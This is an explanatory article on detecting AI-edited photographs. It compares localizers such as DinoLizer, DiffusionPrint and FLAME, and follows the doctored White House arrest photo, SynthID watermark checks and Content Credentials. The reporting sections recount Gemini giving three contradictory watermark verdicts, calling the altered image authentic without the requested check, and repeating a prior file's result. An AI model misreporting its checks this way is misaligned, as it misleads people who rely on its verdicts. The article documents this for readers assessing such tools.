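Localizers do best on pasted-back output because the restored original background gives them the contrast they need, as CAT-Net's and TruFor's scores on TGIF2 showed. Pasting back also removes the trace that most whole-image detectors depend on, so those detectors do best on fully regenerated output. Mareen and colleagues left pasted-back images out of their newer detector tests, saying that whole-image detectors "consistently fail" on them, but B-Free is a partial exception, with an AUC of 0.87 on Nebioglu and colleagues' pasted-back edits. Researchers are also adapting localizers to regenerated output. Doi and colleagues, for example, try to separate the autoencoder's artifacts from those of the diffusion process.

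One remark by Nebioglu and colleagues seems to contradict the pattern. They write that methods based on sensor noise, such as PRNU, succeed on regenerated images, where the noise is disrupted everywhere, and fail on pasted-back ones, where the background has its original noise again. Their measurements confirm the part about noise. The PRNU correlation disappeared from regenerated backgrounds and came back exactly in restored ones, because those are the original pixels. But they did not run a localizer to test whether the methods succeed or fail as they describe.

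The remark makes sense if the analyst wants a single verdict on whether the picture came straight from a particular camera. With 96 percent of the canteen photograph restored, the camera's pattern would match almost everywhere, and the picture could easily pass as genuine on an overall score. But the remark is backwards if the analyst wants to find the beer, because the test by Lukáš and colleagues looks for a region without the camera's pattern in a picture that otherwise has it. A pasted-back edit should produce such a region. In a regenerated frame, the pattern is missing from the beer, the wall and the driver's face alike, so its absence can't be used to locate the glass.

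The same distinction limits the paper's second proof, on the best accuracy any detector could reach. The proof splits the statistical difference between edited and real pictures into one part for the background and another for how the edited region relates to the background. Restoring the original pixels reduces the first part to zero but can increase the second, because the new beer then sits among real camera noise. Nebioglu and colleagues assume that the increase is smaller than the reduction, and report that this holds for masks of up to about 80 percent of the picture. Even then, the proof only lowers an upper limit on accuracy, and that limit is above 100 percent whenever the total difference (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) exceeds 2. The proof therefore doesn't rule out a localizer that detects the edit by comparing the beer with the wall behind it.

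## DinoLizer and DiffusionPrint: locating edits in fully regenerated images

When an inpainting tool regenerates the whole image, its decoder leaves traces everywhere, so detecting those traces doesn't locate the edit. If the tool adds a beer to a photograph of a driver, for example, the same decoder produces both the beer and the wall behind the driver. A localizer has to distinguish content the tool invented (the beer) from content it redrew based on the original photograph (the wall).

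In a fully regenerated image, the edited area can differ only slightly from the rest. Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos measured the fine detail in patches of real and generated images before and after inpainting. Regeneration removed high-frequency content from the real patches, which made them resemble generated ones, so the amount of fine detail doesn't reliably show where the edit is. But TruFor could find many edits in regenerated images after fine-tuning on TGIF2, so some other trace must survive. DinoLizer and DiffusionPrint are attempts to isolate that trace.

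### A separate label for redrawn pixels

Localizers usually learn from images in which every pixel is labeled "edited" or "real". In a regenerated image, both the beer and the wall carry traces of the autoencoder. The beer also carries traces of the diffusion process and is labeled "edited", while the wall is labeled "real" because its content hasn't changed. The network therefore has to treat the autoencoder's traces as a sign of editing in the beer and of authenticity in the wall.

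In DinoLizer, Doi and colleagues resolve this conflict by adding a third label, "autoencoded", for the redrawn wall. The beer is "inpainted", and pixels straight from the original photograph are "real".

DinoLizer builds on DINOv2, a general-purpose image network that cuts a picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and describes each one with a list of numbers that also reflects the rest of the picture. Doi and colleagues start from B-Free's version of DINOv2, which was trained to recognise AI-generated images. They add a layer that gives each patch three scores, which a softmax function converts into probabilities. A patch with scores of 0.2 for real, 1.5 for autoencoded and 2.6 for inpainted gets probabilities of about 6, 23 and 70 percent, so DinoLizer marks it as edited. They also adapt DINOv2 itself with LoRA, a technique that trains small correction matrices, so they adjust 2.4 million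 weights instead of 86 million.

DinoLizer slides a window of 504 by 504 pixels across a large photograph in steps of 128 pixels, because shrinking the photograph to fit the network would blur small edits. In a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a pixel near the middle falls inside up to 16 windows, and DinoLizer adds the scores from all of them. A mask that covers 4 percent of that photograph contains about 214 patches, enough to roughly outline a glass.

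Moving from two labels to three raised DinoLizer's average F1 over nine test sets from 0.60 to 0.64. In a version that kept DINOv2's weights fixed, the third label raised F1 from 0.50 to 0.58. Letting DINOv2 adapt therefore mattered at least as much as the extra label. However, five of the nine test sets contain pasted-back images, which keep the original background, so the third label can make little difference there. The average may understate how much the label helps with regenerated images, for which Doi and colleagues give no separate comparison.

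### DinoLizer's results on FOSSIL

Doi and colleagues also built a test set, FOSSIL, with 12,704 edits of COCO photographs. They chose masks of widely varying sizes, and the edits either remove objects or replace them with similar ones. Half the images keep their original background. The generators include several versions of Stable Diffusion and two newer instruction editors, FLUX Kontext and Qwen's image editor.

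These are the F1 scores on FOSSIL, SAGI and TGIF:

| Localizer | FOSSIL, pasted back | FOSSIL, regenerated | SAGI, pasted back | SAGI, regenerated | TGIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DinoLizer | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| TruFor | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| CAT-Net | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

DinoLizer is about as good as TruFor on FOSSIL's pasted-back images and more than three times as good on the regenerated ones. The result is more impressive because some of the generators, such as Stable Diffusion 3 and the two instruction editors, were not in its training data. But its training photographs and FOSSIL's both come from COCO. On SAGI's regenerated images, some of which come from other collections, DinoLizer's F1 was only 0.40. TruFor beat it by 12 points on TGIF, even though some of DinoLizer's training data came from TGIF.

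DinoLizer's F1 stayed nearly constant when Doi and colleagues lowered the JPEG quality from 100 to 40, and it held up when they saved the images as JPEGs a second time. Added noise lowered it noticeably. The JPEG tests used CocoGlide, a set of 512 pasted-back edits, so it is unclear whether the traces in regenerated images survive compression equally well.

### DiffusionPrint's matched patches

DiffusionPrint addresses the same conflict with contrastive learning, which trains a network to produce similar representations for some patches and different ones for others. Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos match 64×64-pixel patches in two ways.

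For real photographs, DiffusionPrint takes a patch, such as a piece of wall, and the same patch after Stable Diffusion 2.1, SDXL and FLUX.1 have each edited something elsewhere in the picture. The network is trained to describe all four versions alike, so it learns to ignore the changes made by the autoencoder. For generated content, DiffusionPrint starts with a picture made entirely by one of these models, has that model's inpainting version redraw part of it, and matches a patch from before the redrawing with the same patch afterwards. Both versions came from the same model, so the network learns what that model's output has in common.

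A generated patch inside a real photograph is not matched with any other patch, because matching the beer with the water it replaced, for example, would teach the network to ignore the edit. These patches are used only as contrasting examples.

The network turns each patch into a vector *z*. If *z*⁺ is the vector of its partner and *n*₁ to *n*ₖ are the vectors of contrasting patches, the loss is:

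*L* = −log [ exp(*z*·*z*⁺/*τ*) / ( exp(*z*·*z*⁺/*τ*) + Σⱼ exp(*z*·*n*ⱼ/*τ*) ) ]

The dot products measure similarity. The fraction approaches 1, and the loss approaches 0, when the patch resembles its partner much more than it resembles any contrasting patch. The constant *τ* is 0.07, which magnifies small differences in similarity. Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos contrast each patch with the 512 most similar patches of the opposite category, so a generated patch is compared with the real patches most easily confused with it.

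Suppose the similarity to the partner is 0.9 and the similarity to each of the 512 others is 0.6. The loss is then about 2.1, even though the partner is the closest match. If training lowers the other similarities to 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.02.

They also trained the network to name the generator behind each patch. To test it, they froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its vectors. The classifier separated real from generated patches with 88.2 percent accuracy. A standard method that matches only altered copies of the same patch reached 75.2 percent, so their matching accounts for much of the accuracy. Filtering out coarse detail, a common step in older forensic methods, cut accuracy to 64.1 percent, so the useful trace is not confined to fine noise.

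The test patches came from 25 generators, 22 of which were not used to train DiffusionPrint. Accuracy on the other three was only slightly higher, at 89.9 percent. However, the simple classifier appears to have been trained on examples from all 25. The result shows that DiffusionPrint's vectors contain useful information about new generators, but an analyst facing a new generator would have no labelled examples for training the classifier.

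### Replacing Noiseprint++ in TruFor

To locate edits, Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos put DiffusionPrint into TruFor in place of Noiseprint++. They fine-tuned both versions on TGIF2's regenerated images with object masks, then tested them on object masks and random rectangles. These are the F1 scores:

| Generator | Objects, Noiseprint++ | Objects, DiffusionPrint | Rectangles, Noiseprint++ | Rectangles, DiffusionPrint |
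|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| SDXL | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| FLUX.1 [schnell] | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| FLUX.1 [dev] | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| FLUX.1 Fill [dev] | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The improvement is larger on rectangular masks, which suggests that the new signal makes TruFor rely less on which objects are likely to have been edited. The signal hardly helps with SD2. In one of the published failures, TruFor with DiffusionPrint still marks a prominent object that nobody edited.

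Mareen and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, adding random rectangles to the original TruFor's training images. It works about as well as DiffusionPrint on objects, with an average F1 of 0.72, and better on rectangles, with an average of 0.78. Nobody has yet reported combining the two methods.

Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos also trained a version of DiffusionPrint without FLUX.1. Used in TruFor, this version had an F1 of 0.73 to 0.87 for objects on the three FLUX.1 variants, nearly as high as the full version. But the rest of TruFor had trained on TGIF2's regenerated images, which include FLUX.1's, so the result doesn't show how well a complete localizer would work on an unfamiliar generator. The researchers also didn't test pasted-back images. They suggest combining DiffusionPrint with camera noise in a system that could handle both pasted-back and fully regenerated images.

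### Why CAT-Net scores 0.23 in one paper and 0.89 in another

Doi and colleagues report an F1 of 0.23 for CAT-Net on TGIF, whereas Mareen and colleagues report an average of 0.89 on TGIF2's pasted-back images, which include TGIF's. Both teams used the second version of CAT-Net without retraining it, with a cut-off of 0.5.

A different choice of images is unlikely to explain CAT-Net's average of 0.23. About three-quarters of Doi and colleagues' images would have to be regenerated to lower it that far, and TruFor's average would then fall to roughly 0.34. TruFor instead scored 0.80, almost exactly what Mareen and colleagues found for it on pasted-back edits by SD2 and Firefly.

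The way the files were saved is a more likely explanation. CAT-Net reads the JPEG coefficients stored in a file, whereas TruFor needs only the pixels, so resaving each picture in another format or at another quality could damage CAT-Net's evidence more than TruFor's. The change would have to be mild enough to spare TruFor, such as a save at very high quality, because the earlier tests on TGIF showed that ordinary recompression weakens TruFor's evidence too.

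CAT-Net also scores lower in Doi and colleagues' tests on other datasets than in other teams' tests. On SAGI, they report an IoU of at most 0.11, while SAGI's developers report 0.21 to 0.39. On CocoGlide, they report an F1 of 0.24, while Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, report 0.41 for the released version of CAT-Net. TruFor shows no similar drop, which again suggests that something about the files or how Doi and colleagues loaded them lowered CAT-Net's scores. But they don't specify the file formats they used, so the cause is still uncertain.

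Published scores for TruFor vary too. On MagicBrush, a set of instruction edits, Doi and colleagues report an F1 of 0.38 for it, while Zhuang and colleagues report 0.03. Differences this large make it risky to rank localizers by scores from different teams.

### FLAME and the claim that artifacts are inevitable

Wang and colleagues argue in a June 2026 paper that diffusion models inevitably leave a measurable trace. Their method, FLAME, compares each pixel with its eight neighbours. For each neighbour it computes tanh(*d*²/*τ*²), where *d* is the difference in colour on a scale from 0 to 1 and *τ* is 0.004, then averages the eight results. Sensor noise should make neighbouring pixels differ in real areas, while generated areas should be smoother, with larger differences along the boundary between the two. A small network turns the map of these averages into a rough mask, and SAM refines the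 outline.

*τ* is so small that a difference of two brightness levels in one colour channel gives a value of 0.999. The map therefore mainly shows where neighbouring pixels are almost identical, as they also are in a photograph of a plain, evenly lit wall. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that smooth areas of real photographs can cause false alarms, and they rely on SAM to rule these out.

Wang and colleagues' proof that this gap is inevitable is circular. Sensor noise with variance *σ*² in each colour channel adds 6*σ*² to the average squared difference between neighbouring pixels. They assume that this average is lower in generated areas than in autoencoded ones by at least (1 − *κ*) · 6*σ*², where *κ* is between 0 and 1, and then conclude that the edited region falls below its surroundings by the same amount. They support the assumption with research showing that neural networks learn coarse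 patterns before fine ones, but that doesn't guarantee a gap in every generator's output.

The experiments are better evidence for FLAME than the proof. On five datasets outside its training data, FLAME averaged an F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.32 for TruFor. On edits by Google's Nano Banana, its F1 was 0.30, which rose to 0.45 after fine-tuning on 500 images from Qwen's editor. FLAME is weakest on removals, because the generated background closely resembles the real background around it. On edits by Qwen's editor, its F1 was 0.46 for replacements and 0.26 for removals.

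### Learning to locate edits without masks

Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Less Supervision, Better Generalization*, take nearly the opposite approach to DinoLizer's. They agree that the usual masks mislead a network by labelling redrawn pixels as real, but they drop the masks and train their method, ReGFLoW, only on whole images labelled real or fake.

ReGFLoW divides an image into a grid of 16 by 16 cells and scores each one. Training pushes the most suspicious cells of a fake image to score higher than the most suspicious cells of a real one. The network also receives the difference between the image and a copy passed through Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, since generated content usually changes less on another pass.

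In tests on partial edits from the OpenSDI benchmark, ReGFLoW, trained without masks on Stable Diffusion 1.5, had an F1 of 0.49 on that generator, while MaskCLIP, which trained with masks, had 0.76. On FLUX.1, which neither had seen, ReGFLoW scored 0.29 and MaskCLIP 0.18. Over all four unfamiliar generators, MaskCLIP scored slightly higher, with 0.42 to ReGFLoW's 0.39. Training without masks seems to help most with generators that are very different from the one used in training.

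According to Mareen and colleagues, all of OpenSDI's partial edits are pasted back into the original photograph. Lee and colleagues came closest to testing regenerated output when they passed the edited images through SDXL's autoencoder before running their detector, which lowered F1 by 3 to 5 points. The small drop is encouraging, but a method that learns to find any trace of generation could also mark areas that were regenerated but not deliberately edited, such as the redrawn wall.

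### Using the original photograph to make masks

Training with masks is especially hard for chat-based editors, which don't provide any. Lee and colleagues found that subtracting the original from the edited picture is an unreliable substitute for a mask. When they asked three current editors to replace a red bus with a yellow taxi, the results also differed from the original in viewpoint, lighting and background texture.

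Zhuang and colleagues' SIGMA compares the content of the original and edited pictures instead of their pixels. It runs both through DINOv2 and looks for patches whose features differ. A language model also extracts the intended change from the edit instruction, such as replacing water with beer, and a segmentation model finds those objects. SIGMA combines the two sources because an editor may change things that nobody asked for. It also trains on photographs paired with their own autoencoded copies, for which the correct mask is blank.

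On DEAL-300K, a dataset of instruction-based edits, SIGMA's masks scored an F1 of 0.76. Pixel subtraction reached at most 0.46, even after some mask cleanup. SIGMA can't check a photograph without the original to compare it with. It is meant to produce training data, and Zhuang and colleagues used it to add masks to about 1.1 million edited images.

Fine-tuning four older localizers on such data raised their average F1 on five test sets from 0.20 to 0.41. Much of the gain came from the pictures, since fine-tuning on the same pictures with masks from an older method gave an average of 0.37. One localizer did better with the older masks than with SIGMA's.

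### Checking one photograph

DinoLizer's F1 of 0.53 on regenerated images is hard to apply to a single image like the canteen photograph. It could mean that the tool outlines about half of every edit, or that it outlines half of the edits almost perfectly and misses the rest. In the second case, a map that marks the glass neatly would be stronger evidence of an edit than the average suggests, and a blank map would be only weak evidence that the photograph is unedited.

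The average also leaves out unedited photographs. Doi and colleagues don't report how often DinoLizer marks part of an unedited photograph as edited, and Giakoumoglou and Papadopoulos don't report this for DiffusionPrint. ReGFLoW will nearly always mark something, because it sets its cut-off relative to each image's own scores. On a genuine photograph, the cut-off can be at most 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the scores followed a bell curve, a cut-off that high would still mark about 12 percent of the picture. Someone using ReGFLoW would need to check its separate result for the whole image before looking at the map.

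Those whole-image verdicts aren't very reliable either. ReGFLoW's were right 81 percent of the time on unfamiliar generators. FLAME's accuracy averaged 80 percent over seven datasets but fell to 54 percent after JPEG compression at quality 75. Its F1 for locating edits fell much less, from 0.52 to 0.42, but that score covers only pictures that contain an edit. After compression, FLAME may still help locate an edit in a picture known to contain one, but be almost no use for telling whether a picture has been edited.

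Suppose a picture desk checks 1,000 photographs, 20 of them edited, with a tool that correctly classifies 80 percent of the edited photographs and 80 percent of the genuine ones. It flags 16 edited photographs and 196 genuine ones, so fewer than 8 percent of its flags are correct.

DinoLizer's third label could help with one common false alarm. If the driver's photograph had only been sharpened with an AI tool, a good three-way map would show the whole frame as "autoencoded" and nothing as "inpainted". Doi and colleagues trained DinoLizer on such images but don't report how often it labels them correctly.

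An analyst should start with the earliest available copy of the file, since CAT-Net in particular depends on its compression history. If a localizer marks the glass, running the same tool on genuine photographs of similar tables, saved in the same way, is a useful check. If it marks the glasses in those too, its map is weak evidence of whether the driver was drinking beer.

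## The White House arrest photograph: a watermark check with three different answers

Localizers usually work from the edited picture alone. When the White House posted a doctored photograph in January 2026, reporters also had an earlier version, so they could see what had changed. They had much more trouble identifying the software used.

### Two versions of one photograph

On 22 January, federal agents in Minnesota arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney, over a protest that disrupted a church service in Saint Paul. One of the church's pastors is a local official of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). That morning, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem's X account posted a photograph of the arrest showing Levy Armstrong with a neutral expression. About half an hour later, the White House posted a version with tears running down her face and a caption calling her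 a "far-left agitator". CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest* shows the two versions side by side, and they look the same apart from the face. Vice President JD Vance reposted the tearful version.

When CBS News asked whether someone had altered the photograph, the White House press office sent a link to a post by its spokesman Kaelan Dorr. "Enforcement of the law will continue," Dorr had written. "The memes will continue." The administration had often posted AI-generated pictures, but this one was realistic, as Huamani (2026) points out in *The White House vows ‘the memes will continue’*, and it contained no sign that it was a joke.

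Nobody has publicly established which tool made the edit or whether anyone drew a mask. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, told CBS News that the method was unclear but likely involved AI. The matching backgrounds are consistent with either a masked edit pasted back into the original or a chat-based editor that redrew the whole frame closely enough for nobody to notice.

Whatever the method, this was a semantic edit, because it made a composed woman look distraught. Jordan Kushner, one of Levy Armstrong's attorneys, complained that it would prejudice potential jurors. In The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI*, Jeffrey Lichtman, a defence lawyer not involved in the case, thought some people might interpret her apparent fear as guilt. Ron Kuby, another uninvolved defence lawyer, doubted that any judge would impose a meaningful sanction for the edit.

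### What SynthID adds to a picture

The Intercept tried to identify the tool with SynthID, a watermark developed by Google DeepMind. When one of Google's models creates or edits a picture, it embeds an invisible signal in the pixels for a matching detector to read. Unlike the accidental editing traces that CAT-Net and TruFor look for, a watermark is added deliberately, so it can only reveal edits made with tools whose makers chose to include it.

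The signal is in the pixels, so it can survive a screenshot, which discards any information attached to the file. According to Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, it also usually survives rescaling, recolouring and compression, but many alterations together may destroy it. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, found that the detector missed a Google-made picture when given a photo of it on a screen.

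Google has published few figures on how often the detector is wrong. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, cites an October 2025 paper in which DeepMind researchers tested a variant of the watermark meant for outside partners. Across worst-case alterations, their detector recognised 99.72 percent of marked images while wrongly flagging 0.1 percent of unmarked ones. The next best method recognised 83.37 percent. These are Google's own tests, and they don't cover the public checking tools.

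Suppose those rates held for the picture desk with 1,000 photographs, 20 of them edited. If all 20 carried the watermark, the detector would find practically all of them and wrongly flag about one genuine photograph. That is far better than the detector in the earlier example, whose flags were wrong more than nine times in ten. But if only five of the 20 came from tools that add the watermark, the detector would miss the other 15. A positive result is therefore strong evidence that a participating company's AI processed the picture, while a negative result is weak evidence that no AI did.

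Google's explanations of a negative result don't quite agree. According to its help page, a negative result means that Google's AI did not create or edit the picture, though another company's might have. In the FAQ for a newer checking site, as Rijo reports it, the result means only that the detector found no confident signal, perhaps because heavy modification had degraded it. The FAQ's explanation fits better with Google's admission that the watermark can be lost.

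The size of the edit also matters. In February 2025, Google began watermarking edits made with Reimagine, a generative tool in Google Photos. Google's *We’re bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025) warns that some of these edits may be too small for SynthID to label and detect, such as recolouring a small flower in the background. The help page still lists "Likely too small an edit" as a common reason for an unclear result. It doesn't give a minimum size, so readers can't tell from it whether a glass of beer or a tearful face would be large enough.

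If an AI editor pastes only the generated region back into the original photograph, the watermark presumably covers only that region, whereas an editor that redraws the whole frame can mark all of it. SynthID would then be least reliable on small pasted-back edits, which most whole-image detectors also miss.

### Three checks through Gemini

In January 2026, most people could check for the watermark only by uploading a picture to Gemini, Google's chatbot, and asking about it. For *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide*, The Intercept's reporters uploaded the White House picture as saved from X, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's version, and asked whether SynthID had detected Google's AI.

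Gemini's first answer was that Google AI had likely generated or modified all or part of the first two images. The answer referred to "technical markers" in both files and described Noem's version as apparently the original. The Intercept reported that the White House had doctored the photograph with Google's AI.

A few hours later, a Google spokesperson said the company could not reproduce the result and asked the reporters to send the files and try again. This time, Gemini called the White House picture "an authentic photograph". It didn't mention SynthID, although the reporters had asked for it by name. It also described Levy Armstrong as stoic, although the picture they had asked about showed her in tears.

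Less than an hour later, they tried a third time. Gemini now cited SynthID and said that the image was not made with Google AI, but that the tool could not detect whether other AI products were involved.

Google kept asking for the exact wording of the first prompt, which the reporters had not saved. They gave the company the files and a description of the prompt so it could search its logs. Katelin Jabbari, a communications manager at Google, said the company was trying to understand the discrepancy and that nobody there had managed to replicate the first result. Jabbari's last reply was "Sorry, don't have anything for you." On 24 January, The Intercept revised its original story and headline to reflect the later answers.

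Either the picture contained a watermark that the third check missed, or it contained none and the first answer was wrong. The Intercept could not determine which, because outsiders had no easy way to check for one except through Google.

### The detector and the chatbot

Gemini's answers involve two separate systems, a detector that examines the pixels for the watermark and a language model that writes the reply. Google explains in *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* that Gemini checks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning" to respond. A user told that a photograph is authentic may therefore be getting the detector's result, or only the language model's impression of the picture.

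The second answer looks like such an impression. It mentioned no watermark check and seemed to describe the wrong version of the photograph, so it is probably not evidence either way about whether the watermark was there. The conflict is between the first and third answers, which both cited SynthID.

Tests in July 2026 showed that Gemini could misreport the detector's results. For *Warning*, an analysis for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, Schenk used four files: a photograph and a video shot with a phone, and an image and a video made with Gemini. In each of four chats, Schenk uploaded one file, asked Gemini whether it had a SynthID watermark, then did the same with a second file. Each pair combined a real file with an AI-generated one, so the correct answer changed, but Gemini repeated its first answer every time.

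Gemini was right about the first file uploaded but gave the same result for the second. A real photograph uploaded after an AI image therefore appeared to have a watermark, and in the reverse order the AI image appeared to have none. This suggests that the detector worked and that the error arose when the chatbot reported the detector's findings. Other staff at Lead Stories reproduced the problem with different files. On 16 July, Google told them that it had rolled out a fix worldwide, and their tests appeared to confirm this.

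The same fault doesn't explain the first of the three answers in January very well. The White House picture was the first file The Intercept uploaded, so Gemini had no earlier result to repeat, and it gave Noem's version a different verdict in the same reply. The two sets of tests were also six months apart. Still, Schenk's results show that Gemini can give a wrong answer even when the detector is right.

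Schenk recommended starting a new chat for every file. The Intercept's experience is also a good reason to save the exact prompt and the full reply.

### What the other evidence proved

Noem's earlier post was the most useful evidence, and readers could assess it without any software. Two copies of the same photograph can't show two different expressions, so somebody must have edited at least one of them.

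The comparison doesn't show which copy was edited. Image search tools found that Noem's version appeared online first, but someone could, in principle, have removed the tears before that post and released the real picture later. Kushner's account makes that very unlikely. He was there during the arrest and told The Intercept that his client was calm and "definitely wasn't crying", though a sceptic might want more than her lawyer's word.

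Levy Armstrong's husband filmed the arrest. Brook and Raza (2026), in *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*, report that the video lasts more than seven minutes and shows agents handcuffing her and leading her to a government vehicle. She does not appear to cry at any point. One agent was recording her on a phone, and when she objected, the agent replied, "It's not going to be on Twitter." If someone took the photograph after she got into the vehicle, the video would not show that exact moment, but it still supports both Kushner's account and Noem's version.

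When asked whether the photograph was altered, the White House press office neither denied it nor explained how the tears got there. Calling the picture a meme comes close to an admission, but it doesn't identify a tool.

The SynthID check contributed least, because even three positive answers would have shown only that Google's AI had processed the picture, and a harmless change to the lighting could leave the same watermark. The check was the only evidence that pointed to a particular company's software, and its answers contradicted each other. The Intercept's claim that the photograph was doctored therefore still held after Gemini's reversal, but its claim about Google's AI lost its main support.

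### Which checker reads which marks

The tools have improved since January. On 19 May 2026, OpenAI began adding SynthID to images made with ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface, through a partnership with Google. It had been attaching Content Credentials, signed metadata about a file's origin and edits, since 2024. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains why the company uses both. Metadata can describe a file's history in detail, but a screenshot or format change can remove it. A watermark holds less information but is more likely to survive such changes.

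OpenAI also opened a public verification page where people can check an image for either signal. If the page finds neither, it gives no firm conclusion. OpenAI's help pages list several reasons why one of its own images might show no signal, including stripped metadata, a degraded watermark and an image made before the signals were available. The watermark was not yet available in January 2026, so anything made with ChatGPT that month, including an edit of the arrest photograph, would lack it.

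For several months, people had to know which company's checker to use, because Gemini could not recognise OpenAI's watermarks even though both companies used SynthID. On 7 October, Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone, after previously limiting it to selected testers. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026), which announced the change, describes the detector as a standalone platform covering Google's AI and tools from industry partners, so people can use it without a chatbot.

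| Checker | SynthID watermarks it reads | Content Credentials it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Google's | Those from approved products of many companies |
| OpenAI's verification page | OpenAI's | OpenAI's |
| SynthID Detector | Google's, OpenAI's, Nvidia's and Kakao's | None |

Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* adds that support for Apple is coming soon. None of these companies makes Stable Diffusion or FLUX, the models used for most of the edits in the benchmarks described earlier, so the SynthID Detector would normally find no watermark in an edit made with either.

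A dedicated site removes the risk that a chatbot will garble the result, but independent researchers can't easily test its accuracy on thousands of known images because, Rijo notes, the site's terms ban bulk checking by software. OpenAI has offered automated access to its own checker since 31 July.

The SynthID Detector would also be a better way to check the White House picture than asking Gemini. A positive result would support the first of the three answers, but a negative result wouldn't rule out an edit by another company's model, or a Google edit too small or too degraded to detect.

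### What a positive result leaves open

A week after the Detector opened, President Trump posted photographs on Truth Social of restoration work at the White House, including a before-and-after comparison of a column. The Verge reported that the "after" picture appeared to be AI-edited, and gen-ai.news' *Trump posts AI-edited photo to brag about White House restoration work* (2026) summarises its findings. Google's detection tool labelled the picture "made or edited with OpenAI". Reddit users had noticed that the number of steps differed on the two sides of the column, and that neither number matched the "before" picture. The two pictures also had suspiciously similar camera angles and shared much of their fine detail.

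These observations support each other. The label indicates that OpenAI's software processed the picture, and the steps suggest that the software generated part of the building. Because the angles are similar, someone could plausibly have made the "after" picture from the "before" one. Workers could still have restored the column even if someone edited the photograph, so somebody would have to look at the column to find out.

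Without the mismatched steps, the label would have been much weaker evidence of deception. Over the Thanksgiving weekend, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna posted a photograph that many people called fake because it contained a SynthID watermark. Khanna said he had used AI to censor some family photos visible in it. If so, the scene was real and the watermark was accurate. Novak (2026), in *That's Not Natalie Harp With President Trump. But Is It AI?*, reports that not everyone believed him.

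Descriptions of the watermark can encourage this mistake. Simons (2026) writes in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that its presence "almost guarantees" that AI generated a file, and OpenAI's help page likewise treats a positive result as proof that its tools generated the image. Google's wording, "generated or edited", is more accurate. OpenAI does add that its checker doesn't confirm whether an image is accurate or appears in the right context.

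Novak's main subject is a set of viral pictures that seemed to show Trump kissing an aide on a golf course. ZeroGPT, a detector that doesn't depend on watermarks, rated the image "93% real", and a second detector also classified it as real. The SynthID Detector found OpenAI's watermark, which was still there after the pictures had been through Photoshop. Because Khanna's photograph had carried the watermark too, Novak did not rely on the watermark alone. Novak also pointed out that the woman's face didn't match the aide's, the lettering on Trump's hat was garbled in one version, and no reliable source had reported such a kiss.

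### A damaged bridge with no original to compare

Noem's post made the arrest photograph unusually easy to check, but a picture that circulated in England in December 2025 had no counterpart to compare it with. After a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire, an image on social media appeared to show major damage to the Carlisle Bridge, a railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it and found it intact. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports that the hoax delayed 32 passenger and freight services.

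Noem's picture was useful because it showed the same moment as the doctored one. An old photograph of the bridge would have been little help, because the earthquake might have damaged the bridge after the photograph was taken.

A BBC journalist ran the image through an AI chatbot, which identified places that might have been manipulated, according to GDN Online. A chatbot's opinion of a picture is weak evidence, as the Gemini checks showed a month later. It would have been reckless to send trains over the bridge on that basis before the inspection settled the matter.

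Lord Hendy, the rail minister, later described the procedure in a written answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025). Network Rail treated the image like any unconfirmed report, such as a phone call from a member of the public. In such cases, its teams slow or stop trains and send staff to inspect the site, while others check drivers' reports, CCTV and structural sensors. Staff can therefore act before anyone decides whether a picture is fake, but one convincing image can hold up a railway line even when the checks work as intended.

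How the picture was made is less certain. Lord Hendy called it AI-generated, but *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025), a commentary by the law firm CMS, states that its precise origin was unverified and that AI was only suspected. The inspection proved that the damage was false but not how the picture was made, much as the comparison with Noem's photograph proved that the tears were false but not how they were added.

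Network Rail could check the claim because the bridge was still there to inspect. But if a day has passed since the lunch when a manager receives a picture of the bus driver with a beer, the glass is gone, so the manager would have to ask whoever else was in the canteen or find an earlier copy of the photograph.

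## Content Credentials and tamper watermarks: marking a photograph before it is edited

The arrest photograph was easy to check because an earlier copy happened to be online. Several schemes try to make this check possible for any picture by recording information about it before anyone edits it. With SynthID, by contrast, an AI tool marks its own output. A mark made at capture could expose edits by any tool, including Stable Diffusion and FLUX, but only in photographs that were marked before they were edited.

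### Two 256-bit hashes

Such a scheme needs a way to decide whether a later copy is still the same picture. The usual tool is a hash, a short string of bits that software computes from a file. SHA-256, a cryptographic hash, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing a single bit of the file unpredictably changes about half of the hash's bits, so in practice two files with the same hash are identical. But a harmless re-save breaks the match as completely as an edit that adds a glass of beer.

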